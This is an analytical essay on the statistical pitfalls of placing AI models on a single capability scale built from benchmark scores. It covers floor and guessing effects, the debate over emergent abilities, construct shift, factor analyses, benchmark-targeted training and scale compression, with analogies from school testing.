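Many links between benchmarks depend on weak models' results on hard tests, which are often zero or about what random guessing would earn. A score at this floor puts an upper limit on a model's capability but no lower limit. As Ho and colleagues point out, GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 is much stronger. The forum post *a benchmark is a sensor* compares a benchmark to an instrument that responds only within a limited range of capability, and a model at the floor is below that range.

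### Near chance on a multiple-choice test

Suppose a model gets 54 of 200 four-option questions right, or 27%. The log-odds of 27% is −1.0, so an IRT curve with a slope of 1 and no guessing term puts the model one unit below the test's difficulty.

But a model that knew nothing would get 50 of the 200 four-choice questions right on average by guessing, and would get 54 or more over a quarter of the time. We can allow for this by assuming the model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random. Its expected score is then k + 0.25(1 − k), so a score of 27% gives a k of about 2.7%. This correction lowers the model's log-odds by 2.6 units, from −1.0 to −3.6.

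The 95% interval around 27% runs from about 21% to 33%, so k could be anything from 0 to 11%. If k is 11%, the model is 2.1 units below the test's difficulty, and if k is 0, it could be arbitrarily weak. The uncorrected estimate of −1.0 is above this range.

| Right answers out of 200 | Log-odds without correction | Share known after correction | Log-odds after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | −1.2 | below zero | none |
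| 54 | −1.0 | 3% | −3.6 |
| 60 | −0.8 | 7% | −2.6 |
| 80 | −0.4 | 20% | −1.4 |
| 130 | 0.6 | 53% | 0.1 |

The correction removes a bias but adds no information. An increase from 54 to 60 right answers is only about one standard error, but it moves the corrected estimate by a whole unit.

Without the correction for guessing, a weak model also gets a higher ability estimate on a harder test. A model that only guesses averages 25%, or −1.1 in log-odds, on any four-option test. Its estimated ability is therefore −1.1 if the test's difficulty is 0, but 2.9 if the difficulty is 4.

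### Why the guessing rate is hard to estimate

The three-parameter model handles guessing inside the curve, through its floor c:

P = c + (1 − c)σ(a(C − D)).

The simplest choice is to set c, the probability that a very weak model answers a question correctly, to one divided by the number of answer options. Estimating c from the data is harder because it requires results from very weak models.

For example, suppose a question's curve could have either c = 0.25, slope 1 and difficulty 0, or c = 0, slope 0.9 and difficulty −0.57. For models with capabilities from 0 to 3, the chances of success under the two curves never differ by more than one percentage point. At capability −3, they are 29% and 10%. If nobody has tested a model that weak, we can't tell from the data which curve is right, even though their difficulties differ by more than half a unit.

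Li and colleagues left out the weakest 0.1% of their models because the near-zero results made the three-parameter fit unstable.

Models also don't always guess evenly among the options. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) analyzed 114 models' answers to questions from seven benchmarks. They first estimated the models' capabilities with c fixed at chance, then held those estimates fixed and let c vary by question. They note that c can be below chance when a wrong option attracts the models. TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, has many such options because its developers chose questions that GPT-3 got wrong.

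A score at chance doesn't prove that a model has no knowledge of the material. Suppose a model can answer 20 of 200 four-option questions, picks a tempting wrong option on 60, and guesses on the other 120. On average it gets 20 + 0 + 30 = 50 right, the same as blind guessing. The correction for guessing can also overstate a model's knowledge. A model that can always rule out two of the four options, but no more, scores 50% on average, which the correction treats as knowledge of a third of the answers.

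Flawed questions cause the same problem at the top of the curve. If 10% of a benchmark's questions have a wrong answer key, a model that answers everything correctly scores 90%. A fit with a maximum of 100% then places that model 2.2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, however strong the model is. Land and Bikel therefore give each question a ceiling as well as a floor, and look for questions on which stronger models match the key less often than weaker ones. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, excluding those with no clear best answer, 95% had a wrong key. That figure is somewhat circular, because they relied on other strong AI models to judge the keys.

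### Zero right answers

On open-answer questions, guessing earns almost nothing, so the floor is zero. Suppose a model solves none of 50 tasks. A model with a true success rate of 5.8% would fail all 50 about one time in twenty, so the result is compatible with any rate up to about 6%. With a slope of 1, that limit would put the model at least 2.8 units below the benchmark's difficulty. If it had failed all of 500 tasks, it would be at least 5.1 units below. Neither result limits how much lower the model's ability could be.

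The log-odds of a zero score are minus infinity, so an analyst who works with log-odds has to replace the zero with a small positive number. Replacing it with 1% gives −4.6, and replacing it with 0.1% gives −6.9. The choice between these two replacements alone changes the result by 2.3 units, which is as large as the difference between a 50% score and a 91% score.

Epoch AI makes a choice like this for the ECI. It describes scores with a beta distribution, which can't produce exactly 0 or 1, so it raises any score below 0.001 to 0.001 before fitting. Because it subtracts chance first, it also raises multiple-choice scores that are at or below chance. The model with 48 right answers in the table would enter the fit at 0.001 and the one with 54 at 0.027, although both may be guessing.

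The effect on the ECI is smaller than 2.3 units because the fit doesn't use log-odds directly. For a benchmark whose noise level is at the centre of Epoch AI's starting assumptions, replacing a zero with 0.01 instead of 0.001 would raise the capability that best fits that one score by about 0.8 log-odds units. On WeirdML, which has a gentle slope, that is about 10 ECI points. A model's other scores reduce the effect further, since every model in the index has at least four scores between 10% and 90%. But the fit still includes these models' floor scores, so the choice of 0.001 has some influence.

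### Why new benchmarks can look too hard

Floor scores also leave a benchmark's difficulty uncertain. Suppose the best model has a capability of 2.6 and scores 2% on a new benchmark, which is −3.9 in log-odds. The benchmark's difficulty is 6.5 if its slope is 1, but only 3.9 if its slope is 3. We can't determine the slope until some models score well above the floor.

Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably somewhat too high, because few models do well on these benchmarks and most of the scores are therefore on the flat part of the curve. They don't measure the size of the error, but the direction makes sense, since a score near the floor rules out low difficulties but not high ones. If a chart shows the latest benchmarks far above the latest models, some of that distance may disappear once models start to solve them.

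The paper also acknowledges that its curve runs from 0% to 100%, although guessing scores about 25% on a four-option test and errors in a test can keep the maximum below 100%. The problem affects even its reference benchmark, WinoGrande, which has two options per question. Random guessing there scores about 50%, and the curve predicts the same score for a model whose capability equals WinoGrande's difficulty of 0. Judged on WinoGrande alone, a model that only guesses would therefore get a capability of 0 instead of a very low one. The current ECI avoids this by subtracting the chance score.

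Ho and colleagues simulated scores to see whether they could detect a sudden acceleration, but they kept only scores between 5% and 95%, so the simulations don't test the method on scores near zero.

### The dispute over "emergent" abilities

Floor effects led to an earlier dispute about whether AI abilities appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it from the smaller models' scores. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), when their scores jumped. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

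One of their examples shows how easily people misread a floor score. Even the largest GPT-3 model scored at chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suggested that its design might be the cause. But PaLM, a later and larger model without the design changes they had suggested, scored above chance.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps came mainly from the scoring. Suppose an answer has five digits and counts only if all five are right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, its score is p⁵:

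| Chance of getting each digit right | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 77% |

The chance per digit improves steadily, but on a test of 100 questions the first model will almost certainly score zero and the last will seem to have acquired a new ability. (Real digits aren't fully independent, as the researchers acknowledge.)

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in performance come from strict scoring, using GPT-3 and its successors on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Giving credit for partly correct answers turned the jumps into smooth improvements. With strict scoring but many more questions, every model scored above chance. The paper also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities others had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing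 scoring rules.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They found that on six tasks, the probability that models assigned to the right answer was already rising while scores stayed at the floor. But they didn't think strict scoring explained all the jumps, because some appeared on classification tasks, where no answer is partly correct.

Later research partly supports both views. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave models a very large number of attempts at each question and found that small models were improving steadily at levels too low for the usual tests to detect. On some tasks, though, the improvement sped up with model size more than their formula allowed. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) found that a flat average can hide two opposite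 trends. As models grew, their results first got worse on hard questions and better on easy ones. Both trends then reversed, and the average rose sharply once results on the easy questions started to improve again.

Other results are harder to explain by scoring alone. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on MMLU and a similar Chinese test during training. Accuracy, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score (a measure of error in predicted probabilities) all began to improve at about the same point. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many models to do addition, each from a different random starting point. The results fell into separate clusters, even with a continuous measure of error.

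The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also criticises the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search for jumps. Four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get an emergence score of 8.5, which is below the threshold, although most people would call the rise from 20% to 90% a jump.

Poor resolution therefore explains some of the jumps but probably not all of them. Either way, two systems that both score at the floor can still differ in capability.

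### How to measure models at the floor

The most direct remedy is to give weak models easier tests. Li and colleagues choose questions by their Fisher information, which is the squared steepness of the curve divided by P(1 − P). A four-option question with a slope of 1 provides information of 0.15 when its difficulty matches the model's capability and 0.0056 when it is three units too hard. One well-matched question therefore provides as much information as about 27 that are three units too hard. An open-answer question that is three units too hard provides 0.045, eight times as much as the four-option one. But somebody has to run the old models again, and each easier test adds a link with its own error.

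Evaluators can give partial credit without running new tests if they kept the models' answers. But partial credit changes what the score means, which is why Hu and colleagues object to it. A model that gets four digits of a sum right has still got the sum wrong, and a program that is almost correct may not run. Partial credit could also reward a model for copying digits from the question.

For some models, evaluators can use the probability that the model gives to the right answer. They can then see a rise from 1% to 5% even if the model never picks that answer. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, built an IRT model for such probabilities. In their simulations, 2 test-takers were enough to estimate the questions' difficulties reliably, while right-or-wrong data needed 30 to 60 times as many. The simulations favoured this method because the probabilities had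 very little noise and came from the same kind of curve that the researchers then fitted.

This method requires a model's internal probabilities, which companies often don't provide. A higher probability for the right answer also doesn't always produce a higher score, as Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* If the probability of the right answer rises from 20% to 30% while that of a wrong answer rises from 25% to 40%, the model still picks the wrong one.

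Hu and colleagues' method, PassUntil, needs only the model's answers. The model attempts a question until it has succeeded once or twice or has reached a limit, such as 100,000 attempts. Its score is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. This can detect a success rate of 1 in 100,000, which is −11.5 in log-odds. Placing a model that far below a test requires assuming that the IRT curve keeps its shape at such low rates, which is impossible to confirm from ordinary benchmark scores.

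Repeated attempts are very expensive on tasks that need more than a short answer, such as UK AISI's simulated network attack. They also don't help when guessing earns points, and with enough attempts, some guesses will be right even on open-answer tests. For example, in a task where models name a film from emoji, the researchers had to remove titles that are common words, such as "it". In the AIME mathematics competition, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right.

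Dropping floor scores is easy, but it makes weak models look stronger. A model with a true success rate of 2% will score zero on 50 questions about 36% of the time. If we discard those zeros, the average of its remaining scores is 3.1%. Epoch AI's rule avoids this particular bias by including or excluding whole models, but it leaves out models without enough scores in the middle range.

The last option is to report the model as "below range" and treat its score as an upper limit on its capability. This doesn't require replacing the zero with another value if the fit uses counts of right and wrong answers instead of a percentage. The probability of failing all 50 tasks is (1 − P)⁵⁰, which is close to 1 for any very weak model and drops quickly as capability approaches the test's difficulty. CAISI's fit to individual tasks treats failures this way. The model's position on the scale then comes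 from its other tests, and if it has none, the published table can give only the upper limit.

An upper limit on an old model's capability may be enough to compare it with a newer generation. If the benchmark in the 50-task example has a difficulty of 0 and a new model has a capability of 3, the new model is at least 5.8 units ahead of the old one. But we can't fit an ordinary trend line to a limit, so a chart of AI progress would have to start with a later model.

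## Does the scale measure the same thing at both ends?

Even if no score were near the floor, the tests at the bottom of the scale might measure different skills from the tests at the top. In school testing, this is called construct shift. Grade 3 mathematics is largely whole-number arithmetic, while Grade 8 mathematics has much more algebra. A pupil who is slow at times tables may be good at rearranging equations, or the reverse. A vertical scale reports a "mathematics" score for both grades, so if a pupil gains 100 points between them, we can't tell from the score how much of the gain is in arithmetic and how much is in algebra.

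AI scales cover a wider range of tasks than that. Ho and colleagues list ten benchmarks released before 2020. Nine of them consist of short questions about language, general knowledge or common sense, and the tenth is the puzzle set ARC-AGI-1. Many of the newer benchmarks involve long stretches of work:

| Benchmark | Released | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 2016 | Supply the last word of a passage |
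| TriviaQA | 2017 | Answer trivia questions |
| HellaSwag | 2019 | Pick the likeliest continuation of a short text |
| PIQA | 2019 | Pick the sensible way to do an everyday physical task |
| OSWorld | 2024 | Operate a computer |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2024 | Repair real software |
| The Agent Company | 2024 | Do office work in a simulated company |
| DeepResearch Bench | 2025 | Write research reports with accurate citations |

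A model answers a PIQA question by choosing between two options, but to repair a program it has to find the relevant files, form a plan, make changes and notice when a change breaks something else. METR's software tasks show the same kind of shift, from picking out a file name to writing a working program.

### How the mix of tests changes the number

Suppose AI models had only two skills, knowledge and long tasks, and every benchmark tested just one of them. If the benchmarks all had the same slope and we already knew their difficulties, a model's estimated capability would be roughly the average of its two skills, weighted by how many benchmarks of each kind it took.

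Suppose two models have identical skills, 2 for knowledge and 4 for long tasks. The first took four knowledge tests and one long-task test, so its capability score is (4 × 2 + 1 × 4) / 5, or 2.4. The second came out a year later, when long-task tests were more common, and took one knowledge test and four long-task tests. Its score is 3.6. The scale shows 1.2 units of progress even though the two models have the same skills.

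A joint fit with free slopes, like the ECI's, can hide the problem. Suppose knowledge improves by 0.5 units a year in every model and long-task skill by 1.5. The software can give the long-task benchmarks three times the slope of the knowledge benchmarks and explain every score perfectly with one steadily rising capability. Because the two skills rise in a fixed ratio, nothing in the fit shows that there are two.

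The fit goes wrong only when the two skills stop improving together, either because developers as a group shift their effort from one skill to the other or because one company's models have an unusual profile. In the first case, the index bends up or down even though only one skill has sped up or slowed down. The rate of progress in the Rosetta Stone paper nearly doubled in spring 2024, and we can't tell from a single number whether models began improving faster at everything or only at some things.

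### How good is the case for a single dimension?

One capability number predicts most benchmark scores fairly well, at least for recent models. It would predict most of them badly if the benchmarks measured unrelated skills. When Ho and colleagues compared predicted and actual scores for each benchmark, most of the predictions were close. Two of the benchmarks with weaker fits provide little evidence either way, because CommonSenseQA 2.0 had very few scores and most of the scores on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, were crowded near the bottom.

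Where there are enough data, the misfits differ by company. Claude models did better than predicted on coding and worse on images. Google's models did the reverse, with Gemini 2.0 Flash scoring below its prediction on SWE-bench Verified. Random error wouldn't produce this pattern, although Ho and colleagues call it only weak evidence of specialisation.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham looked for such patterns systematically with principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second that captures the most of what is left, and so on. The first component captured about half the variation. Its largest weights were all positive and between 0.19 and 0.30, so it is close to a plain average.

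The second component was barely larger than random data would produce, but its content is hard to dismiss. The Agent Company, two computer-use benchmarks and the Factorio game had high positive weights, while video understanding, visual physics and the hardest FrontierMath problems had negative weights. Burnham first described it as, roughly, being good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and maths. A colleague who saw it immediately said it was Claude. The five models that scored highest on the component were all Claude models, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

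Two details of the method limit what we can conclude about a long scale. Burnham filled in missing scores using scores from the five most similar models, which may make the data look tidier than they are. More importantly, the analysis used only benchmarks from 2023 onwards, so it left out HellaSwag, TriviaQA and the other tests that the bottom of the scale depends on.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (March 2026) found an even stronger first dimension. It applied factor analysis, which looks for hidden variables that would explain the correlations between tests, to the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it (a loading of 1 would mean that the benchmark measured only that factor). The paper treats this as evidence for a general capability, but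 also as a weakness of current testing, because ten benchmarks that all measure the same thing leave other abilities unmeasured.

Factor studies have produced conflicting results, though. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one 2023 study found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while another that year found only one. The blog attributes the conflict to unmet preconditions, including having a set of tests broad enough to cover the relevant abilities.

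Whether a scale appears to measure the same thing at both ends sometimes depends on the units of the scores. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed language models' scores on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks from a public leaderboard. With ordinary percentage scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance shared by the tasks. In his preferred analysis, which used log-odds, as IRT does, and added a term for language model size, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%.

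Kearns attributes much of the breakup of the dominant factor to the treatment of model size. But when he used log-odds without a size term, the two largest factors still held 41% and 37%, so the change of units seems to have split the dominant factor. That is a little worrying, because transforming the scores doesn't change the models' abilities. His factors may also correlate with each other, so something general could still underlie both.

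### Why a strong first factor doesn't settle it

Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated. A factor analysis would find one dominant dimension, age. Within a single school class, the correlation would mostly disappear.

For example, suppose we test equal numbers of models from 2020 and 2026 on two skills. Within each year, the skills are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1, but the average on both is 4 units higher in 2026. Pooling the two years raises each skill's variance from 1 to 5 and gives the skills a covariance of 4. Their correlation is therefore 4/5, or 0.8, and the first principal component captures 90% of the variation. That is more than any of the studies above found, even though this example has no general ability, only improvement in both skills over six years.

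Epoch AI gives the same warning about the correlations between its benchmarks, because models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL to Claude Opus 4.5, so they correlate highly with other tests with a similar range. The long-document test Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, and rankings on different tests can differ more over such a short period. The ECI's correlations with its component benchmarks have a median of 0.90 but go as low as 0.46.

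Model size can have the same effect as time. In Kearns's data, the average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 once he removed the part of each score that size predicted. So size explains some of the agreement between tasks, but much of it remains.

The largest of these studies supports a general factor but also finds variation specific to each benchmark. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than 4,000 open models' answers to individual questions on six benchmarks. They compared six possible structures and preferred a bifactor model, in which every question depends on one general factor and one factor specific to its benchmark. A one-factor model predicted held-out answers nearly as well. Given one right and one wrong answer, the bifactor model assigned the right one a higher chance of success 95% of the time, compared with 90% for the one-factor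 model.

The general factor rose reliably with model size, but most of the benchmark-specific factors didn't. Many of the models were fine-tuned or merged versions of a small number of base models, so they don't amount to over 4,000 independent test-takers. The researchers allowed for this in their later analyses, but a factor found among closely related models may not carry over to models built differently.

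None of this shows whether the factor measures the same thing in each generation of models. We could test this by fitting the 2020 and 2026 models separately and checking whether the shared benchmarks have the same difficulties and slopes in both groups, after adjusting for differences in the scale's zero and unit. If they do, the scale has what psychologists call measurement invariance. A benchmark that fails the test has differential functioning. The test is hard to run for the two ends of the AI scale because few benchmarks have informative scores from both groups.

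*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that we shouldn't assume invariance even between contemporary models. If a company fine-tunes a model on legal text, its legal answers improve and its average MMLU score can rise, even if it gets worse at chemistry. The paper calls it absurd to say that such a model has gained general intelligence, so the same MMLU score can't mean the same thing in models tuned on different data. The paper doesn't object to leaderboards as competitions, only to treating them as measurements.

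That seems too strict for models with similar training, where one number predicts most of the scores. It is more convincing for models from different generations, because GPT-3 learned mostly by predicting the next word of text, while recent models have also been trained heavily on particular kinds of task.

Burnham describes two explanations for the dominant dimension that would look nearly the same in benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on everything, so a developer who improves it gets better results on all tests. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate but rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. He takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding didn't automatically produce exceptional results in mathematics.

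The difference matters a lot for a long scale. In the deep world, a point of capability could reflect the same ability in 2020 and 2026. In the contingent world, the first factor reflects whatever the industry was working on at the time, so its meaning would change whenever the industry's priorities did, even if it explained 75% of the variance every year.

### Training towards the tests

Construct shift comes from a change in the tests, but a score can also change meaning when the test stays the same and the preparation changes. A class that has spent a month on past papers will score higher than its mathematical ability alone would predict. Similarly, developers can train a model on tasks that resemble a benchmark, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the ECI will then overestimate the model's capability. Epoch AI also reports some evidence that companies with open-weight models do this more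 aggressively. If so, the gap between open and closed models is larger than it appears on the index.

Some of this training produces a real skill. A model trained on thousands of software repairs may well be better at repairing software, including software that no benchmark contains. But it can be misleading to treat that gain as evidence of general capability. Hardy and colleagues found that models set up for instruction-following were 1.82 units higher on the factor specific to the instruction-following benchmark, after allowing for size and other kinds of training. On the factor specific to MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning about stories, they were 1.03 units lower, although that estimate was much less stable. A one-dimensional scale would combine both effects into a single capability score, which would depend on which of the two benchmarks the scale included.

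Ho and colleagues tried to measure how much training towards benchmarks inflates models' scores. They reasoned that developers have the most to gain from high scores on the benchmarks they advertise, so they labelled a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight leading developers had publicly reported a result on it. They then checked whether models looked more capable on those benchmarks than on the rest.

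1. They kept only benchmarks from 2024 or later, because the unreported ones tend to be newer and harder.
2. This left nine reported benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld and FrontierMath. They compared these with the ten unreported ones that had scores from the most models.
3. They estimated every model's capability twice, once from each group. To put the two results on one scale, they placed a single reference benchmark in both groups, and they repeated the exercise with different reference benchmarks.
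4. For comparison, they split the benchmarks into two groups at random, 100 times for each reference benchmark.

Models averaged 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks. Ho and colleagues equate this to a sixth of a year of progress, which fits the faster pace they found after spring 2024. At their overall rate of 0.55 units a year, it is more than a fifth of a year. Random splits often produced gaps as large, with p-values ranging from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaging 0.22. The researchers conclude that there is no statistically significant evidence of optimization or selective reporting.

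That is a fair summary, but the test could easily have missed an advantage equal to half a year of progress. We can estimate this from the published figures. If the p-values are one-sided, their average of 0.22 corresponds to a gap of 0.77 standard errors. The average gap is 0.12 units, so the standard error is about 0.16 units. A true gap would have to be about 2.5 standard errors, or 0.39 units, for a test at the usual 5% level to detect it four times out of five. That is roughly 9 points on the ECI and more than eight months of progress at the overall rate. If the p-values are two-sided, the same calculation gives 0.27 units, or about six months. Both estimates are rough because they assume normally distributed errors and use the average gap and p-value.

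The comparison also can't isolate the effect of training to a test. The reported group is heavy on coding and mathematics, while the unreported benchmarks include games, creative writing and identifying places from photographs. If models are better at coding than at creative writing relative to the general trend, there would be a gap even if no one trained to a test. But training on software tasks probably helps on unreported software benchmarks too, which would make the gap smaller. The comparison begins in 2024, so it provides no evidence about the older benchmarks at the bottom of the scale, whose questions have had the most time to leak.

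### What school testing does about it

Psychometricians have three main responses to construct shift, and all three now have AI counterparts.

**Several dimensions.** The analyst can give each test-taker more than one ability. With two skills, the IRT curve becomes

P = σ(a₁C₁ + a₂C₂ − d),

where a₁ and a₂ are the question's slopes on the two skills and d reflects its difficulty. An algebra question might have a small slope on arithmetic and a large one on algebra. Hardy and colleagues' bifactor model has this form, with the general factor as the first skill and the benchmark's own factor as the second.

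Ho and colleagues would like to see versions of their scale with more than one dimension, but their table may have too few scores to support many dimensions. The one-dimensional fit has about five scores for each of its 253 unknowns. Two dimensions would require about 466 unknowns, and four would require about 886, leaving 1.5 scores for each. In the four-dimensional version, a model with seven scores would need four capability estimates. Old models mostly took tests of one kind, so some of their estimates would be little more than guesses.

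**Projection onto one dimension.** If people still want a single score, the analyst can estimate the skills separately and then combine them with fixed weights. In the earlier example, equal weights give both models a 3, whichever tests they took. CAISI similarly applies fixed weights to five subject areas, but without estimating separate skills first. The choice of weights is at least explicit, unlike in a joint fit.

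The choice between reasonable projections matters most for the strongest models, which are the ones people most want to compare. When Hardy and colleagues ranked thousands of models by their general factor instead of by the leaderboard average, the two rankings correlated at 0.86, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there. But only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% remained in the top 1%.

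Projection can't give the oldest models a definite score. A 2020 model that would score zero on every long task has only an upper limit for its skill at long tasks, so its weighted score has only an upper limit too.

Schools report mathematics and reading on separate scales. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* does the same for software engineering and mathematics. It keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability using only its scores in one subject. A model needs scores on at least two benchmarks in that subject. A model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well on mathematics as we'd expect from a model with a general score of 160, but less well on other things.

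The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI added 34 and ran a new joint fit before calculating the cyber scores. Some models, such as an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, have a cyber score but no general one.

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude, including recent ones, have scored higher on software than on the general index. The weakness in mathematics may be fading, since the math scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general scores. So even the second dimension that Burnham found in 2025 data may already mean something different.

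Separate scales are good at showing which models have an unusual profile for their time. They don't show whether software skills have grown faster than mathematical ones, and Epoch AI warns against using them for that, because its method makes every subject rise at the same overall pace as the general index. In the lockstep example, long-task skill grew three times as fast as knowledge, but the joint fit gave the long-task benchmarks three times the slope. With those slopes fixed, separate estimates of the two skills rise by exactly the same amount each year. Comparing growth between subjects requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the models' own results, such as human completion time.

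## Is the scale compressed at its ends?

A scale can measure the same skill throughout its range and still distort the size of differences in that skill. In the early 1980s, some American school tests built with IRT showed pupils' scores getting closer together in the higher grades, while older methods showed them spreading out. Psychometricians argued for years about whether the spread of scores really shrank.

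Whether the scale is compressed at its ends affects who seems to be catching up. Suppose the average score rises by 100 points between grades 3 and 6 while the standard deviation falls from 60 to 40. A pupil who stays one standard deviation below average gains 120 points, and one who stays one standard deviation above gains 80. If the standard deviation rises from 40 to 60 instead, the weaker pupil gains 80 points and the stronger one gains 120. The pupils keep the same ranks in both cases, so whether the gap between them narrows depends on the choice of scale.

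### Error, complexity or method?

Kolen and Brennan's *Score Scales* lists the papers in this dispute, the earliest of which appeared in a single journal issue in 1984. In that issue, H. D. Hoover favoured grade equivalents, which report a score as the grade whose typical pupil would earn it. G. R. Burket replied, and Hoover answered him. Gregory Camilli was still replying to Burket and Wendy Yen in 1999.

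Camilli's papers focus on measurement error and estimation, and *Scale Shrinkage in Vertical Equating* (Camilli, Yamamoto and Wang, 1993) studied the problem for national surveys. Error could produce shrinkage because maximum likelihood estimates contain error as well as the real differences between pupils, so noisy tests make pupils look more spread out than they are. If the true standard deviation is 1 in every grade, and the error has a standard deviation of 0.75 in grade 3 and 0.3 in grade 8, the estimates will have standard deviations of 1.25 and 1.04. The spread seems to shrink by a sixth only because the grade 8 test is more precise.

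Yen (1985), in *Increasing Item Complexity*, suggested that harder questions need more skills at once. Suppose an easy question depends only on arithmetic, and a hard one depends equally on arithmetic and reading. If the two skills are unrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard deviation of only 0.71. If the hard question has the same slope on each skill as the easy one has on arithmetic, its slope on the average is twice as steep. This matches the pattern Yen was trying to explain, in which scores bunch up and slopes get steeper as tests get harder. She derived an approximate formula for the effect and used it to predict shrinkage in simulated data. That makes her explanation plausible but doesn't prove that it was the cause in real schools.

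The best evidence on how much the method matters comes from Briggs and Weeks (2009), in *The Impact of Vertical Scaling Decisions on Growth Interpretations*. They built eight vertical scales from the same set of pupils' answers to individual questions on Colorado's state reading test from 2003 to 2006, varying the IRT model, the linking method and the way of estimating ability. One cohort of pupils moved from grade 3 to grade 6 in that period, and the other from grade 4 to grade 7. The choice of method stretched or compressed the scale and changed the apparent pattern of growth. But growth slowed in the higher grades on all eight scales, and Briggs and Weeks found little evidence of shrinkage on any of them.

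So shrinkage isn't inevitable with IRT. But this result comes from one subject in one state, and the gap between a third-grader and a seventh-grader is probably a poor guide to the gap between GPT-3 and a 2026 model.

### How a full step becomes a tenth of one

The cause that carries over most directly to AI is an estimation method that pulls uncertain results towards an average. In its simplest form,

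estimate = average + reliability × (measured value − average).

Reliability is the share of the variation in measured values that comes from real differences rather than error. Suppose the average capability is 2, and two models have true capabilities of 3 and 4. The weaker model took many suitable tests and has a reliability of 0.9, while the stronger one took a few unsuitable tests and has a reliability of 0.5. Each estimate is the average plus the reliability times the measured distance from the average. If the measured values equal the true capabilities, the estimates are 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9 and 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.0, so a true difference of 1 appears as 0.1. With a reliability of 0.4, the stronger model would get 2.8 and rank below the weaker one.

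Briggs gives an example of this in his simulation of grades 3 to 6. He gave every grade a true standard deviation of 1, then estimated pupils' abilities with a method that pulls each estimate towards the average for the pupil's grade. The estimates had standard deviations of 0.92, 0.83, 0.91 and 0.89. Someone comparing only grades 3 and 4 would think the spread had shrunk by a tenth. The estimated growth between grades was about right because each grade had its own average.

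AI models don't come in grades, so their scores would all be pulled towards one average, which would also shrink the gaps between generations. By a rough calculation, if Briggs had pulled all his pupils' scores towards one overall average, the gap between grades 3 and 6 would have been about 1.5 instead of 1.8.

Working with average scores can also compress a scale. In a smaller simulation, Briggs set two grades 0.8 units apart and applied Thurstone's method, which starts from the percentage of pupils in each grade who answer a question correctly. The method gave a gap of 0.34. Part of the difference is a change of unit, but part arises because each percentage mixes strong and weak pupils. The benchmark averages used in some AI indices similarly mix easy and hard questions, but the ECI's slopes can largely correct for that, so averages are a smaller concern than the pull.

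### What the penalty could do to an AI scale

Ho and colleagues include an L2 penalty in the Rosetta Stone fit but don't specify which estimates it applies to. If it applies to capabilities and difficulties, it would pull both towards a point near the middle of the scale during the fit, because they set WinoGrande's difficulty to zero only afterwards.

We can illustrate the size of the effect with an invented model whose true position is one unit above that middle point. We assume that the penalty is 0.1 times the square of the model's estimated distance from the middle, that the model has scores on seven benchmarks with a slope of 3, and that the benchmarks' difficulties are already known.

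| Seven scores of | Estimated distance from the middle |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.98 |
| 98% | 0.59 |

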